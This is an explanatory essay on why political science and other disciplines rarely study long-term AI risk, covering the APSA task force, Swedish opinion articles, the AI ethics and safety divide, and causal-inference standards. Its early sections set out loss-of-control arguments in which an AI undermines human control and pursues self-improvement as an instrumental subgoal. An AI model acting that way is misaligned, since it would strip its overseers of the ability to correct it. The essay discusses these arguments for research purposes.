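# Why political science and other academic disciplines find long-term AI risk hard to study

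## The question and the background it needs

Political scientists study power and government, including how people win office, why states go to war, what holds institutions together, and why groups often fail to act on shared interests. Since the early 2000s, a separate field called existential risk studies has developed to study threats to human survival, and advanced artificial intelligence has become one of its main subjects. Much of the debate in this field is about political questions, such as whether rival states could agree to slow a race to develop AI, who would control a very powerful technology, and what would happen to democracy if governments no longer needed their citizens' work. Yet political scientists have left much of this discussion to philosophers, computer scientists and the staff of think tanks and AI companies.

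This is odd, because political science already has a body of thought on human survival into which long-term AI risk would fit. *How should IR deal with the end of the world* (Simangan, 2023) discusses a description of international relations, the branch that studies dealings between states, as a discipline occupied with survival on a global scale. *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) traces such thinking back to the "nuclear realists" of the years after 1945, among them Bertrand Russell and John Herz. More recently, Sears argued in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* that humanity's capacity to destroy itself overturns established ideas of security.

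There are plenty of questions to study. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists about 400, both institutional and technical, under a handful of scenarios for how states might respond to advanced AI. Meanwhile, policymakers have often deferred to what *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes as an overlapping set of computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Scholars disagree about how broad the concept is. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) found only one author who restricts it to extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. A global catastrophic risk is either as severe as an existential risk but narrower in scope, or as broad but less severe. Vold and Harris also separate direct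 risks, which must be able to kill everyone, from indirect risks, which ruin the conditions people need to survive. They think AI is even less likely to cause extinction directly than indirectly. If they are right, political scientists have more to contribute, because the indirect risks include wars and arms races.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses "AI governance" for both the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI and the research and policy work meant to make that go well. His *AI Governance* (2018) set out an early research agenda that included the problems of inequality and an oligopolistic world market. In *How social science research can inform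 AI governance*, Zhang argued that political science, law, economics and psychology could all contribute.

### The arguments about AI risk

The simplest argument is that AI gives people who want to do harm a capable assistant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley summit, reports that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It remains hard to assess how much material obstacles still hold amateurs back. Most misuse would fall well short of an existential risk, which requires a weapon that reaches nearly everyone or destroys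 what the survivors depend on.

Loss of control is the argument most people have heard of, usually as films portray it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. This covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems undermining it. Vold and Harris break the classic argument into premises. Someone could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over every other form of intelligence, and people might then be unable to control it. A system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals (the orthogonality thesis), so a highly intelligent system could have goals that clash with human values. Almost any intelligent system is likely to adopt certain subgoals, such as improving itself, because they help with nearly any final goal (the instrumental convergence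 thesis), and some of these subgoals would be bad for people.

The conclusion is only that such a system is possible. Vold and Harris decline to estimate its probability, and they note doubts about how a system would gain a decisive advantage. For example, gains in intelligence might have diminishing returns, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio once speculated that every kind of mind faces a wall of complexity. Bengio now chairs the International AI Safety Report, which has a section on loss of control. Based on evidence published before December 2025, he and his colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause it but were improving in relevant areas.

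Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, suggests that readers who find out-of-control machines implausible start from the old problem of political order. Every society has to keep its armies, corporations and parties in line with its purposes, and its patchwork of solutions sometimes fails, as when officers stage a coup. Dafoe regards the control of AI as an analogous problem and expects the two to become entangled. The analogy is not evidence that AI will ever escape control, but it describes the problem in terms political scientists already use.

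Other writers worry about AI that obeys perfectly, and about who would control it. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, the analyst Tom Davidson warned that self-improving AI systems could compress decades of technological development into a few years and give whoever controls them unprecedented political, corporate and military power. Dafoe writes that ubiquitous surveillance, better lie detection and autonomous weapons could all make a totalitarian government harder to remove. These worries rest on the idea that rulers have so far needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, any of whom might refuse.

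The last argument is that people could lose influence over society gradually, without a villain or a sudden event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI replaces workers, both kinds of influence weaken together. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented, which is similar to an argument scholars make about oil-rich states. Companies that grow rich on AI can then use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, making people's loss of influence harder to reverse. Kulveit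 and colleagues think this could end with people unable to secure even their basic needs, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios in this account all assume uninterrupted technical progress. The objection matters because much of the argument is about how institutions behave over decades of steady pressure, and institutions under pressure often change course. Political scientists have the training to ask whether they would do so here.

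### What counts as neglect

Critics of political science often fail to distinguish between ignoring AI, studying its current effects on politics, and studying the most extreme effects it might have. Political scientists do not ignore AI. The *Introduction* (2026) to a task force report from the American Political Science Association (APSA) covers topics from democracy and public administration to national security and the labour market. The question here concerns only the most extreme effects AI might have.

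A sceptic who examines an argument about the extreme effects of AI and rejects it is studying the subject as fully as someone who accepts it. For example, Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* examines a book by Henry Kissinger and his co-authors, who expect states to race to build AGI first, and calls their account contradictory.

The present and extreme effects of AI overlap. A study of how AI speeds up military crises today is also, in part, a study of how a much larger war might start. Anyone who counts publications on extreme effects therefore has to decide where those effects begin, and that decision will change the total. Even when the topic is clear, the total depends on the period searched. An article on E-IR, an international relations website, counted papers on climate change in the field's journals over five years and found none in three of them. A search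 over a longer period found four earlier papers in one of the three, the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*.

### The near-term and long-term labels

Writers on AI have long divided its risks into near-term ones, such as biased algorithms, and long-term ones, such as extinction. "Long-term AI risk" became the conventional name for severe harm from AI systems much more capable than today's. The name made sense while such systems looked remote. In a survey that Dafoe cites, machine-learning researchers gave broadly human-level AI only an 8% chance of arriving within a decade.

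The labels also followed a division between two groups of researchers. Work on AI safety began with thought experiments about superintelligence, while work on AI ethics dealt with injustices that people could already see. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers from the two fields and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the tensions between them. A paper got the lowest mark for engagement if it never mentioned the other field, so the figure is better evidence that the two groups seldom address each other than that they are hostile.

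The subject also met hostility. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie similarly placed extinction in the distant future and feared that attention to it would distract from present dangers. The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asking why anyone should have to choose. He quoted Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on path dependence, the idea that decisions about a technology now may heavily constrain later ones. Dafoe, too, finds that the work needed on the different risks often overlaps considerably.

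Time and money are limited, so the critics have a point about priorities. But "long-term" is now a poor word for what they object to, because it mixes up how soon a harm might come, how bad it would be and how sure anyone is about it. Some forecasters expect very capable systems within a few years. Bengio and colleagues treat everything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress as plausible by 2030. On the faster paths, a "long-term" harm could occur before a doctoral student starting today gets a permanent job.

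The word "long-term" is also easily confused with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Someone who rejects longtermism entirely can still want to prevent an AI catastrophe that could kill them in 2032.

### How academic credit works

People who already hold posts in a discipline make most of the many small judgements that determine what counts as a contribution to it. When a scholar submits a paper to a journal, the editor either rejects it at once or sends it to a few referees, who ask whether it answers a question the field recognises with evidence the field accepts. This process, called peer review, guards mainly against publishing things that are wrong. Price's discussion of risk helps to explain why that can be awkward for the study of long-term AI risk. Referees tend to act like a criminal court, which tries hard to avoid false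 positives, while people who worry about catastrophe want the approach of an emergency room, which tries hard to avoid missing a heart attack.

Political science is also divided into subfields, which in the United States are usually American politics, comparative politics, international relations and political theory, often with methodology as a fifth. Departments commonly advertise jobs by subfield, and journal editors look for referees within the subfield of a paper. A paper on whether states could verify a halt to AI training belongs partly to international relations and partly to computer science, so an editor may struggle to find a referee who can judge all of it.

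This affects young scholars most. A doctoral student spends several years on a dissertation under a small committee, whose members must agree that the topic is feasible and later write the letters that hiring departments read. A new assistant professor at an American research university typically has about six years to build a record before the department decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent post. For that decision, the department asks outside experts whether the work has changed their field, and those who are denied tenure usually have to leave. Other countries organise careers differently, but early publications count heavily in most of them.

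A new subject can gain acceptance in a discipline, and many have, usually by being attached to an old question. AI risk has two practical handicaps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the latest safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts, which referees may not know or respect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists 400 questions but acknowledges that many are still a step or two away from well-defined research projects, so a student cannot simply pick one and begin. A field may also apply what might be called a disciplinary discount, giving work on the future less credit than comparable work on the past or present. Whether political science does so is an empirical question.

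### Five candidate explanations

People who have noticed the gap account for it in five main ways, and different evidence bears on each.

One partial explanation is that political scientists value causal identification, meaning research designs that separate the effect of one factor from everything else that varies with it. An event that has never happened gives them no cases to study this way. Vold and Harris accept that arguments about existential risk have to be theoretical and that nobody can verify guesses about timing by observation. But a lack of cases cannot fully explain the difficulty, because political scientists have written a great deal about nuclear war between great powers, which has never happened either.

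Scholars may avoid studying long-term AI risk because experts have predicted so badly in the past. Researchers can measure that record by comparing old forecasts with what happened. A bad record would help to justify caution, but it would not show that caution is why scholars avoid the subject.

Job advertisements, grants and publication records can provide evidence on whether career concerns keep scholars away from long-term AI risk. One testable prediction is that tenured scholars, who have much less to lose, take up the subject more readily than their junior colleagues. If they do not, fear for one's job explains less than people suppose, although habits formed before tenure may well persist after it.

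Distrust is harder to measure. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* presents talk of superintelligence as a political activity that draws attention away from present systems of control and toward distant catastrophe. A scholar who believes this has a reason to avoid the subject, and better methods would not remove that reason. Interviews and published criticism can show that such distrust exists, but published critics are self-selected and may not represent colleagues who never mention the subject.

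Finally, many scholars may not know the arguments. Justice Everywhere's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Political Philosophers* says that many people will quickly dismiss a high estimate of the danger as science fiction. Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, told the US Congress that policy discussions often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy. Dismissing the danger as science fiction suggests unfamiliarity with the arguments, but the reaction Toner describes is closer to distrust.

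Surveys can ask scholars what they have read, while experiments can test whether reading an argument changes people's views. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) ran such an experiment with the general public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked which difference in badness is greater, the one between no catastrophe and the death of 80% of humanity, or the one between the death of 80% and the death of everyone. Choosing the second implies that extinction is uniquely bad. Among British participants who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, 23% chose the second, compared with 50% in a group that first read a short text about the long-term consequences. In an American sample, the figures were 19% and 39%. A short text can therefore shift a moral judgement about extinction, at least for the length of a survey, but these results do not show whether it would change a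 professor's view of what deserves a research project.

These five explanations can all be true at once, and people do not always report their own reasons accurately. A researcher might tell a colleague that there is no data, because that sounds more respectable than worrying about tenure, even when tenure is the real obstacle. There is little direct evidence about political scientists for any of the five. Much of the existing evidence is about economists, philosophers, AI researchers or the general public, and it may not apply to political scientists.

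## What the disciplines have published

The American Political Science Association (APSA) recently produced a discipline-wide survey of AI, which is good evidence of what political scientists in the United States consider worth studying about it. A topic's absence from this survey means more than its absence from a single journal article, since any one article covers very little.

### The APSA task force

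APSA created its Presidential Task Force on AI, Politics, and Political Science in autumn 2025, with Taeku Lee, Nathaniel Persily and Joshua Tucker as co-chairs. The task force's report is an edited volume meant, according to APSA (2026), to identify questions and lay a foundation for the empirical study of how AI affects politics and governance. Draft chapters appeared in the first week of May 2026. In Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics* (2026), Persily says the subject was changing so fast that the editors felt they had to release the drafts well before publication. Cambridge University Press is due to publish the finished book, APSA (2027), in January 2027, although Stanford's listing says 1 October 2026.

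In *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*, the editors Persily and Tucker (2026) call any attempt to take stock in the summer of 2026 "necessarily fraught", because events are nearly outpacing human academics' ability to analyse them. But publishing delays do not explain much here, since the main arguments about loss of control were already years old when the task force first met.

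The volume is broad. APSA calls it the first comprehensive, discipline-wide assessment of AI's effects, and close to 60 scholars wrote its twelve chapters. In their summary, Persily and Tucker list risks involving information integrity, ideological personalisation, surveillance, democratic accountability and concentrated technological power. The abstract of the *Introduction* adds biased and opaque models and a lack of agreed benchmarks. It also describes an epilogue on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

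AGI, loss of control and extinction do not appear in that abstract or in the abstracts of the chapters on national security, political theory, democracy and the public sector. Any of these chapters may still discuss AGI in passing, but authors use abstracts to highlight what they think matters most.

The omission of extreme risks is clearest in the national security chapter, where a reader would most expect to find them. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) treats AI as a general-purpose technology that improves how states perceive, predict and decide, rather than as a single new weapon. It argues that rivalry increasingly depends on who controls chips, data centres and industrial coordination. According to the abstract, governments are moving away from traditional arms control and towards export controls, standards and voluntary commitments because AI capability is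 hard to measure or verify. Any treaty to slow a race towards AGI would face the same problem, and the problem would matter most there, but the chapter does not mention this case.

The chapter *AI, the Public Sector, and Policymaking* (2026) sorts government uses of AI into 13 categories and warns that states are becoming dependent on private vendors who know more than they do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, Flanigan, Foos and colleagues (2026) use a framework from labour economics to ask which political tasks AI can take over, assist or leave alone. They find that AI can persuade voters better than traditional campaign methods, and they see a risk that platforms and rich organisations will centralise control. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) examines how AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital. Kulveit and colleagues start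 from much the same trends in their account of gradual disempowerment, but they follow them until people can no longer steer their own societies. Political scientists are therefore already studying the early part of that scenario, and they mainly leave out how bad it could get. The abstracts offer no comparable starting point for studying loss of control.

Political theorists do not seem to avoid a topic just because it is speculative. *AI and Political Theory* (2026), to which the philosophers Linda Eggert and Rob Reich contributed, covers justice, democracy, human rights and, according to its abstract, the contested possibility of rights for AI systems. Whether an AI system could have rights is at least as hypothetical as whether one could escape control. But political theorists have an established way of arguing about rights, which they can apply to a new kind of claimant without first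 settling a technical dispute.

The volume's central argument may also draw attention away from extreme outcomes. According to APSA, the contributors argue throughout that AI's political impact depends on regulation, institutions and political choices as well as on technological capability. This is a sensible correction to the view that technology settles everything. But the argument about loss of control is that AI could become so capable that institutions no longer constrain it. The two positions are compatible, since the contributors claim only that capability is not the only factor. Still, scholars who start from the book's position will tend to study institutions and take capability as given.

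Some of the gap exists because political scientists are at an early stage in studying AI of any kind. *AI, Race, and Politics* (2026) reports that the discipline lacks systematic frameworks for analysing when, where and how AI changes racial and ethnic power, a question about systems that governments use today. Political scientists are unlikely to have a mature literature on superintelligence while they are still working out how to study automated welfare decisions.

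### AGI in international relations

Outside the task force, some international relations scholars write about AGI directly. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that the think tank commissioned with Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors draw on expertise in AI, international relations and national security to examine how a race for AGI, mainly between the United States and China, could affect international stability. One point at issue is whether the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous.

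These scholars disagree about how much AGI would change. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers the "wonder-weapons" that people imagine an AGI providing, such as a cyberattack that completely disarms an opponent or a way of revealing where an enemy keeps its nuclear weapons. Either would be alarming, because nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects less dramatic change. She notes that strategists compare AGI to technologies such as electricity and nuclear weapons, and argues that it will probably follow the path of earlier innovations that do not work by physical force.

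The foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands has also edited a book on the subject. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes its contributors as quarrelling with him. Brands argues that stability in an era of AGI will depend on American advantage, while Mark Leonard replies that AI will become a commodity and nobody will keep a lead for long. The reviewer most admires the evidence-based chapters, such as Jacquelyn Schneider's, which uses experiments and wargames to argue that anger and overconfidence are much more likely than fear to make leaders strike first. Schneider can have evidence for her findings partly because they concern human decision-makers and do not depend on AGI existing.

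All of this work starts from rivalry between states, on which the discipline has a century of theory. Loss of control fits less well with theories of international relations, because the adversary would be the AI system itself and the actors in those theories are mostly states.

The RAND collection consists of commissioned papers, and Dumbacher's essay accompanied a Perry World House report. Such publications can reach officials quickly, but a hiring committee may give them little weight. Some peer-reviewed research addresses a related but less extreme question. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a special issue on how AI affects decisions to resort to force. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026), a handbook chapter by a political scientist at Purdue University, describes choices governments face, such as how strictly to monitor AI and whether private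 companies should lead.

The RAND papers and Dumbacher's essay date from the second half of 2025, and Erskine and Miller's introduction from January 2026. This timing is consistent with the gap closing, but also with a few institutes having had money for the subject that year. One would need to repeat a count of publications over several years to tell which explanation is right.

### Opinion articles in Sweden

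*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) is a rare comparison of academic disciplines, based on opinion articles in Swedish newspapers. An archive search found 318 articles from January 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI, but only 74 were really about it. Three researchers with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science divided these among themselves and classified each by its core argument. An article counted as short-term if it concerned a concrete, current problem, and as long-term if it concerned hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

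Of the 74 articles, 11 centred on long-term risk, 31 centred on short-term risk and 32 had no argument about risk at their core. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of the 11 long-term articles. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles and non-governmental organisations wrote ten, none of them on long-term risk. Articles of all kinds became more frequent after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but those on short-term risk increased most steeply.

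Bruinsma and colleagues also break the academic contributions down by discipline:

| Discipline | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Economics | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuroscience | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Physics | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data science | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Computer science | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Social science | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Business administration | 0 | 3 | 2 |
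| Chemistry, linguistics and media science together | 0 | 2 | 1 |

None of the table's nine entries by social scientists is about long-term risk. If social scientists had written about it as often as the other academics in the table, roughly three of the nine would be.

These numbers are easily distorted, however. They add up to 53, but academics contributed to only 35 of the articles, so the table must count some articles more than once, presumably because their authors came from different disciplines. One person wrote all four of the long-term mathematics articles. Without them, there would be seven long-term articles instead of eleven, and the counts for any co-authors' disciplines would fall too. The apparent tendency among mathematicians therefore reflects one person's strong opinion. The social science row also does not separate political scientists from other social scientists.

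The computer science row is more informative, because none of its 15 entries is about long-term risk. The computer scientists presumably understood AI better than anyone else in the sample, and they wrote about present problems just as the social scientists did, so it is hard to believe that political scientists would take up extinction if they understood the technology better. This pattern may be specific to Sweden, though. Bruinsma and colleagues remark that long-term risk seems more prominent among AI developers and computer scientists in the United States.

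None of the three categories covers articles that reject the argument about long-term risk, so some of the apparent silence about that risk could be criticism. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the study, had also co-written two of the 74 articles, one of them under a headline that translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". She had evidently considered the long-term argument and found it unconvincing. Someone else classified both articles to avoid a conflict of interest.

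### AI ethics and AI safety

A comparison by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggests that even researchers who specialise in the harms of AI divide the subject between AI ethics and AI safety. For AI ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, to an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers, for a total of 1,780.

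In titles and abstracts, only the safety papers used words referring to catastrophe, and only the ethics papers used words for racial disparity, injustice and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision. Only safety researchers imagined what the world would look like after AGI. Much of that question is political, including who would govern such a world and what would keep them in check, but the people asking it now are mostly trained in machine learning.

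Both fields study how to explain what AI systems do, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. But they often mean different things by the same word. Ethics researchers see governance mainly as a way to assign liability and keep people accountable, while safety researchers care more about whether systems remain technically reliable. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

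All but 163 papers were classified as disengaged. Of those 163, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without connecting them, 59 brought the two together on a shared problem and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Attacks were more common from the ethics side, but they made up only about 1.5% of its papers, much less than the dispute on social media would suggest.

These counts are uncertain because they rely on a language model's scores, which the researchers checked by rating some papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was at first only 0.48 for how much a paper engaged with the other field and 0.38 for how far it combined the two. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own ratings where they were convinced, so the higher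 figures are not an independent check. The researchers also reviewed every paper the model had first marked as engaged but only 100 of the thousands it had marked as disengaged, so the model may well have missed some engaged papers.

When the two fields engage with each other, it is often over values. Almost a third of the papers that bridge the fields deal with moral reasoning, as do a similar share of those that attack the other side, compared with about a tenth of papers that don't engage with the other field. The dispute is often over whose values an AI system should follow and whether contested values can be combined into a single target. Political theorists have always debated how people who disagree should make collective decisions, so on this subject at least, they could contribute without waiting for better evidence about future AI.

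### The precedent of climate change

Political scientists have accused their discipline of neglecting an important subject before. Javeline in 2014, Keohane in 2015, and Green and Hale in 2017 all said this about climate change. The count of climate papers on E-IR is another example of this criticism.

The comparison is useful because climate change lacks most of the features that make long-term AI risk hard to study. Scientists have measured climate change for decades, governments have negotiated treaties over it, and voters, companies and lobbyists have publicly taken sides, so political scientists had plenty of cases to compare. If political science neglected climate change anyway, a shortage of data cannot be the only reason a discipline neglects a subject. Other obstacles must have contributed, and they may also affect AI. For example, both climate change and AI cut across subfields,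 and understanding either takes some knowledge of another science.

The parallel is limited, because critics of the lack of research on climate change could point to events that had already happened and ask why colleagues were not studying them. There are no such events for human extinction from AI, and a colleague who declines to study it may simply think it will not happen. Very few political scientists could have given that reason for not studying climate change in 2014.

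### What a low count can mean

Any measure of the gap based on counting articles about AI in leading journals depends heavily on the search terms. Political scientists now use AI as a research tool as well as studying it. The announcement of a conference roundtable, BYU's *SPSA 2026* (2026), says that work using generative AI in the discipline has "dramatically increased". A search for "artificial intelligence" would therefore pick up a paper that used a language model to sort parliamentary speeches, which has nothing to do with risk from AI. A search for "existential risk" could miss a study of how AI pushes leaders towards war if the author never used the phrase.

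Suppose someone solved that problem and found that a journal had published two articles on loss of control in a year. That count alone wouldn't show whether the journal had received few papers on the subject or rejected most of them. If it received four submissions and accepted half, hardly anyone is working on the subject, and those who do are treated generously. If it received 100 and accepted two, many scholars are interested and the journal is rejecting nearly all of their papers. Interpreting that 2% rate would also require knowing the journal's usual acceptance rate. If it accepts 5% of all submissions, it is either somewhat harder on this topic than on others or receiving weaker papers on it.

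Submission records would help but not settle the matter, because scholars know roughly what their journals publish, and someone who expects a rejection may never write the paper. An editor would then see few submissions and a normal acceptance rate, and could conclude in good faith that nobody was interested, even though fear of rejection had kept scholars from submitting.

The social scientists in the Swedish sample wrote nothing on long-term risk in newspaper opinion articles either, even though these do not go through peer review. The sample is tiny, and newspaper editors have their own preferences about what to publish, but this is some evidence against the idea that Swedish social scientists were eager to discuss extinction and that only journals prevented them.

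For both the APSA volume and the RAND collection, an institution chose a subject and recruited scholars to write about it, so neither depended on unsolicited papers getting past a journal's referees. RAND and Perry World House asked for papers on AGI and got them, some from people trained in international relations. APSA asked for an assessment of AI and politics, and the abstracts of its main chapters do not mention AGI. Some scholars are evidently willing to write about AGI when asked, which suggests that the shortage is at least partly due to how seldom anyone in the discipline asks.

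## Rules of evidence and events that have never happened

Over the past two decades, political science has become stricter about what counts as evidence that one thing causes another. Research on an AI catastrophe cannot meet the stricter standard because no such catastrophe has ever happened. Political scientists can cite this as a reason not to study the subject, separate from any concern about their careers or suspicion of the people who raised it. It is probably the best argument for giving such work less credit.

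### What it takes to show a cause

Suppose a charity wants to know whether a text message reminding people to vote makes them more likely to vote. Each person i has two possible outcomes, each scored as 1 for voting and 0 for not voting. Yᵢ(1) is the outcome if the person gets the message, and Yᵢ(0) is the outcome for the same person in the same election without it. The effect of the message on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either gets the message or doesn't. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it.

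Sometimes it is reasonable to assume that nothing else would have changed. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on concludes that the switch did it, because the room would presumably have stayed dark otherwise. Holland notes that this conclusion would be much less certain if the light had already been going on and off for no apparent reason.

The other way is to study many people. The charity could send the message to a random half of 10,000 voters and compare turnout in the two halves. This estimates the message's average effect, though not its effect on any one voter. Turnout among the people who got the message estimates the average Y(1), and turnout among the rest estimates the average Y(0). Causal identification means justifying such a comparison. Random assignment justifies it best, though a natural experiment, such as a law that applies only to towns above a certain size,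 can come close.

Suppose the treatment is the arrival of AI systems much more capable than people, and the outcome is whether humanity survives. Historians have many observations of the outcome without the treatment, Y(0), but none of the outcome with it, Y(1), so no amount of historical data is enough to estimate the effect. Waiting would not help much, because there is only one world and all of it would get the treatment at once.

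Holland also insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative. Arguments about AI catastrophe often leave the alternative vague. The comparison could be between advanced AI and no advanced AI, or between a race among states and slower development under a treaty. Political scientists would have more to say about the second comparison.

Extrapolating from the AI systems and political crises that researchers have already seen is risky, for reasons King and Zeng (2007) explain in *When Can History Be Our Guide?* A model in which each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's income, for example, also implies that 50 extra years would add $50,000. King and Zeng fitted a straight line and a curve to the same simulated data. Both fitted about equally well and gave similar predictions within the range of the data, but very different predictions outside it. King and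 Zeng prove that, in general, the further a hypothetical case lies from the data, the more the answer can depend on the choice of model. The usual confidence intervals don't reflect this dependence, because they are calculated as if the model were right.

When a question is that far from the data, King and Zeng think looking for a better statistical model is futile. Researchers need better data, better theory or a different question. Questions about superhuman AI systems are about as far from the data as questions in political science can get.

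But established research has trouble meeting this standard too. King and Zeng applied their tests to the large literature on the effects of democracy and found that many analyses included comparisons with little support in the data. The central conclusion of a well-known study of United Nations peacebuilding also failed their tests.

### How the standard rose in political science

Economists began to insist on experiments and natural experiments in the early 1990s, and political scientists followed later. Scholars call this change the credibility revolution. Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science* by having a language model classify 91,632 articles that 156 journals published between 2003 and 2023. They call a study design-based if its causal claim rests on what determined which units received a treatment. A model-based study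 relies mainly on statistical assumptions, such as that the researcher has controlled for the right variables.

Among quantitative articles meant to explain something, the design-based share rose from 15% to 40%, while the model-based share fell from 57% to 39%. These shares are approximate because the language model's classifications of study design matched those of human coders only 73% of the time.

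The change went furthest at the top of the profession. In the 20 most influential journals, design-based work overtook model-based work in 2016, but it still has not done so in the remaining journals. Authors at the highest-ranked universities use these designs in about half of their explanatory quantitative articles, compared with about 28% for authors at universities ranked around fortieth. Design-based articles are also cited more, although Torreblanca and colleagues warn that differences in topic or quality could explain this. Doctoral students who want jobs at leading departments therefore have a reason to use these designs.

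Critics of the movement complain that it pushes scholars away from big subjects, such as democratisation and state formation, that lack good natural experiments. Those subjects at least have dozens of historical cases. If the new standard discourages research on them, it should discourage research on extreme risks from AI even more, because such events have never happened.

Survey experiments, which typically give people different information and measure how their attitudes shift, made up 44% of design-based articles in 2023. This suggests that one easy way to get research on extinction into a leading journal is to run a survey experiment like the one by Schubert and colleagues. But a study of what people think about extinction provides no evidence about how likely it is.

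The standard applies to less of political science than its prestige suggests. In the sample, 59% of articles were qualitative, normative or formal, and only 9% were design-based. In international relations, the subfield closest to arms races and treaties, 27% of articles in 2023 were quantitative, compared with 84% in American politics. An international relations scholar who writes about loss of control without any treated units is therefore using the same general kind of evidence as most colleagues. In *Measuring the Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, Pepinsky (2025), who counts himself a partisan of the credibility revolution, says one of its lessons is that scholars should deliberately avoid causal language where no design is credible. That lesson rules out some causal claims about AI catastrophe, but scholars can still study the topic.

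According to *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, 63% of papers in applied microeconomics mentioned experimental or quasi-experimental methods in 2024, compared with 39% in a group that includes macroeconomics. Macroeconomists still study depressions and financial crises, although they have few to compare.

Prediction may be a bigger obstacle than causation. Only 240 of the 91,632 political science articles aimed mainly to predict something. That count includes only quantitative work, so it leaves out essays about the future, but referees probably still get very little practice judging papers about what will happen.

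### What eighty quiet years can show

People often treat the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety, and we can calculate how much evidence it provides. For example, in the case of nuclear war, *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard, 2025) points out that no state has used a nuclear weapon in the eight decades since the Second World War.

If the chance of a catastrophe is the same number p every year and the years are independent, the chance of 80 years in a row without one is (1 − p)⁸⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest annual risk compatible with that record at 95% confidence, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80), or about 3.7%. The record rules out only risks above that level.

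Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed to have no deaths or complications in their operations. For 80 years it gives 3.75%, close to the exact answer.

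A small difference in yearly risk becomes a huge one over a century:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

The record is therefore consistent with both low and high annual risk, although it favours low risk, since 80 years without the event are about 20 times as likely at 0.01% a year as at 3.7%. But it barely distinguishes 0.01% from 1%, and most of the disagreement about whether to worry lies in that range.

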